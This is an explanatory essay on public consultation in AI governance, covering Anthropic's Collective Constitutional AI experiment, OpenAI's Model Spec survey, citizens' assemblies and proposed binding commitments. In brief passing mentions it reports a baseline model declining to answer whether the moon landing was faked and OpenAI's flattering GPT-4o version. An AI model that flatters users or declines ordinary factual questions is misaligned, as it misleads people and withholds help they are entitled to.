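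The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. A permanent assembly might reduce the delays that make assemblies awkward to use for questions about AI, because it would already have staff, a budget and a recruitment method when a new question came up.

### From public statements to a trained model

An AI company can act on advice about its own chatbot without waiting for a legislature. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, then trained one to follow them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 people to match US adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on one another's proposals on Polis, a website for large discussions, and could add their own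 after casting 30 votes.

The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trial runs without this filter, many people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. This gives some support to Altman's view that people need some familiarity with AI before they can say what they want from it, although the filter screened for reading and conversation, not use. The filter also excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, however well the sample matched the census.

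Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. The table shows what happened to some of the proposals, with examples from the paper and from Anthropic's shorter account, *Collective Constitutional AI*.

| Proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI should be respectful | Became "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
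| AI should not say racist or sexist things | The researchers merged it with similar proposals into one principle |
| AI should be an ordained minister | Too few people agreed |
| AI should put the common good before individual rights | The two main groups of voters disagreed |
| AI should put individual liberty before collective welfare | The two main groups of voters disagreed |
| AI should report illegal activity | The organisers removed it because the model could not do this |
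| People with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI | The organisers removed it |

The last proposal was about who should use AI, rather than how a chatbot should answer. Removing it was reasonable because the purpose was to write rules for a chatbot, but the removal shows how a consultation on one kind of preference can discard preferences of another kind.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a formula that rewards agreement between groups. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a rule, it scores 0.57 and fails, although over 80% of all participants support it. A rule with 86% support in each group scores 0.74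 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model for all its users, including those who reject them. The formula partly answers this objection by protecting a minority that votes together and so forms one of the two groups, but the 14% of each group who opposed the second rule would still be overruled.

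Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, or written set of principles. One used the public's constitution and the other used one written by Anthropic's staff. During training, another model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and the model being trained learned to give more answers like it. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's had more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

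The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion, so a representative group of people can evidently want a chatbot that doesn't answer as they would.

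Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether a model followed its constitution, and they let the model resolve conflicts between principles. If "be as helpful as possible" and "avoid doubtful information" lead to different answers, the public has not said which should take priority.

The experiment affected Anthropic's products. The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), published less than five months after the results, reports that the company added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. The public had raised this issue, which was missing from the company's own list. Adding it was probably easy, since few people inside or outside Anthropic would have objected.

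The public had no comparable role in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models, but no public consultation. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but complains that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of amending it. Without knowing that, the public can't tell whom they would have to persuade to change it.

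### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the results would not be binding for now. It later ran a consultation on its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

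The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of the Spec's content. OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The company also chose the requests, so participants couldn't raise subjects it had left out.

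OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested new wording, and, separately, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy and product changes that were already under way. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

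OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new version makes clear that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign. The change is mostly a clarification, which a company can make without giving up anything it wants.

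OpenAI turned down two larger requests, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company feared people would use this for political targeting on a huge scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

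OpenAI's caution was defensible, because someone ranking four answers to a single request has little reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests, or when a child pretends to be an adult. The people OpenAI consulted might have changed their minds after hearing about these risks, but the company could have explained the risks and asked them again.

The survey seems unlikely to have had much influence on the decision about erotica. About two months later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer it, as 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* reports. By March 2026, the company had retreated. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was concentrating on what worked and avoiding distractions, and adds that the company seemed to be preparing to go public. One survey can hardly explain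 why OpenAI postponed the idea, announced it and then backed away from it within seven months.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs", has led to many changes. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company wants the transition to advanced AI to be "democratically legible", meaning partly that people can read and criticise its rules. Publishing the rules makes it possible for people to object to them, but OpenAI still decides whether to change them.

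The effects of the deliberative polls that Meta sponsored are even harder to trace. Participants wanted a say in what chatbots remember, but if Meta later gave users more control over this, the reason might have been the poll, a privacy law or a competitor. Outsiders could tell only if Meta listed each finding next to the decision it had influenced.

### Why complaints work faster

Companies can respond much faster to their users than to public consultations. OpenAI took only days to start withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o, and days to bring GPT-4o back after removing it, whereas Anthropic took months to turn one public suggestion into a principle for Claude.

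Part of the difference is technical. OpenAI still had the earlier models and only had to switch them back on, whereas a new principle takes effect only after the company trains a model on it. A complaint about a missing model also has an obvious remedy, unlike a message such as "AI must assist humans".

Money is probably important too. ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers in March 2026, according to Axios. If 1% of them cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, whereas ignoring a panel of 60 people would lose it at most some goodwill.

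Companies therefore have a strong reason to listen to customers about how a product behaves, but much less reason to listen to people who never bought it. Panels and assemblies can include those people, but their advice doesn't have the financial force of customers' complaints, so someone has to give it similar weight.

### Consultation without power

Petit and Oleart think some panels serve their sponsors more than the public. They call it "citizenwashing" when an institution creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of people while disregarding what they say. They argue that the Belgian panel and an earlier European one helped build support for policies that large technology companies had already influenced.

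Their strongest evidence is how the organisers framed the questions. The Belgian panel began from the assumption that AI would continue to develop, and the organisers stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Members could discuss how to encourage good uses of AI, but not whether to develop it at all.

For the earlier panel, held in 2023, the European Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question again left out whether to build them. The organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. When members questioned the experts, an improvisational theatre group gave comic answers alongside the experts' own. One member asked what the metaverse was as late as the last working session.

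The members made 23 recommendations. Three months later, the Commission published its own plan for virtual worlds. In it, the Commission acknowledged the panel but used the recommendations mainly to support its own arguments. It is hard to find a decision that the recommendations changed.

These observations don't prove that the framing determined what the members wanted. Petit and Oleart accept that there is nothing wrong with a panel agreeing with existing policy, and nobody ran a second panel with a more open question for comparison. The Belgian members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment also suggest they did more than endorse what the EU was already doing. But sponsors can't claim that people support developing a technology if those people were never allowed to consider not developing it.

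*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly complains that research projects collect people's preferences for chatbots but give them no power over the final model. Anthropic's experiment went further than most because it trained a model on the public's principles, but the company still decided which of those principles to use in the models it offered customers.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, has a different objection: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." In her view, a government that obeyed a panel would be asking everyone else to defer blindly to people they had not chosen. Critics who agree that panels lack power may therefore disagree about whether to give them more.

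### What a binding commitment would contain

A sponsor can answer the first complaint by promising in advance to act on the result, as South Korea's government did with its poll on nuclear reactors. British Columbia also met Lafont's objection by leaving the final decision to the wider public. In 2004, a citizens' assembly designed a new voting system, which the provincial government had promised to put to a referendum. The proposal won a majority of the votes but fell short of the 60% it needed.

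For AI, a serious commitment would need to settle several things before the first member arrived:

1. The sponsor names the decision, the person or body that will take it and the date. It also says which options are open, including delaying the product or not building it.
2. It sets a level of support, such as 75%, above which it will adopt a recommendation unless a reason on a published list applies. The list might include illegality, technical impossibility or a serious safety risk.
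3. It promises to answer every recommendation in writing by a deadline, and to publish its evidence when it refuses one.
4. It does not launch the product or pass the law until it has replied.
5. If the advice becomes a rule for a model, independent testers check whether the trained model follows it and publish the results.
6. The members meet again after a year to review what the sponsor has done, and the sponsor consults them before reversing a decision.

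Under such a commitment, OpenAI could still have refused to offer erotica in August 2025. But it would have had to say what research it needed, and to consult the participants again before announcing the feature in October. The participants could also have heard from experts on child safety before giving their final advice.

A sponsor can promise only what it controls. Belgium could have promised to raise the nine messages with other EU governments and report their responses, but not to change EU law. A company can promise to change its own product, but its managers can abandon that promise, so the promise would be more credible if it were written into a contract or law that someone else could enforce.

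Binding commitments might also lead companies to ask about minor matters, such as their chatbot's tone, and avoid asking whether to build the next one. An independent body should therefore choose at least some of the questions, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

Such a promise is hardest to make about the pace of AI development. If one company delayed its next model because an assembly told it to, its rivals could carry on, and the public might get little of the slowdown it had asked for. Several leading companies would have to make the same commitment, or governments would have to impose it.
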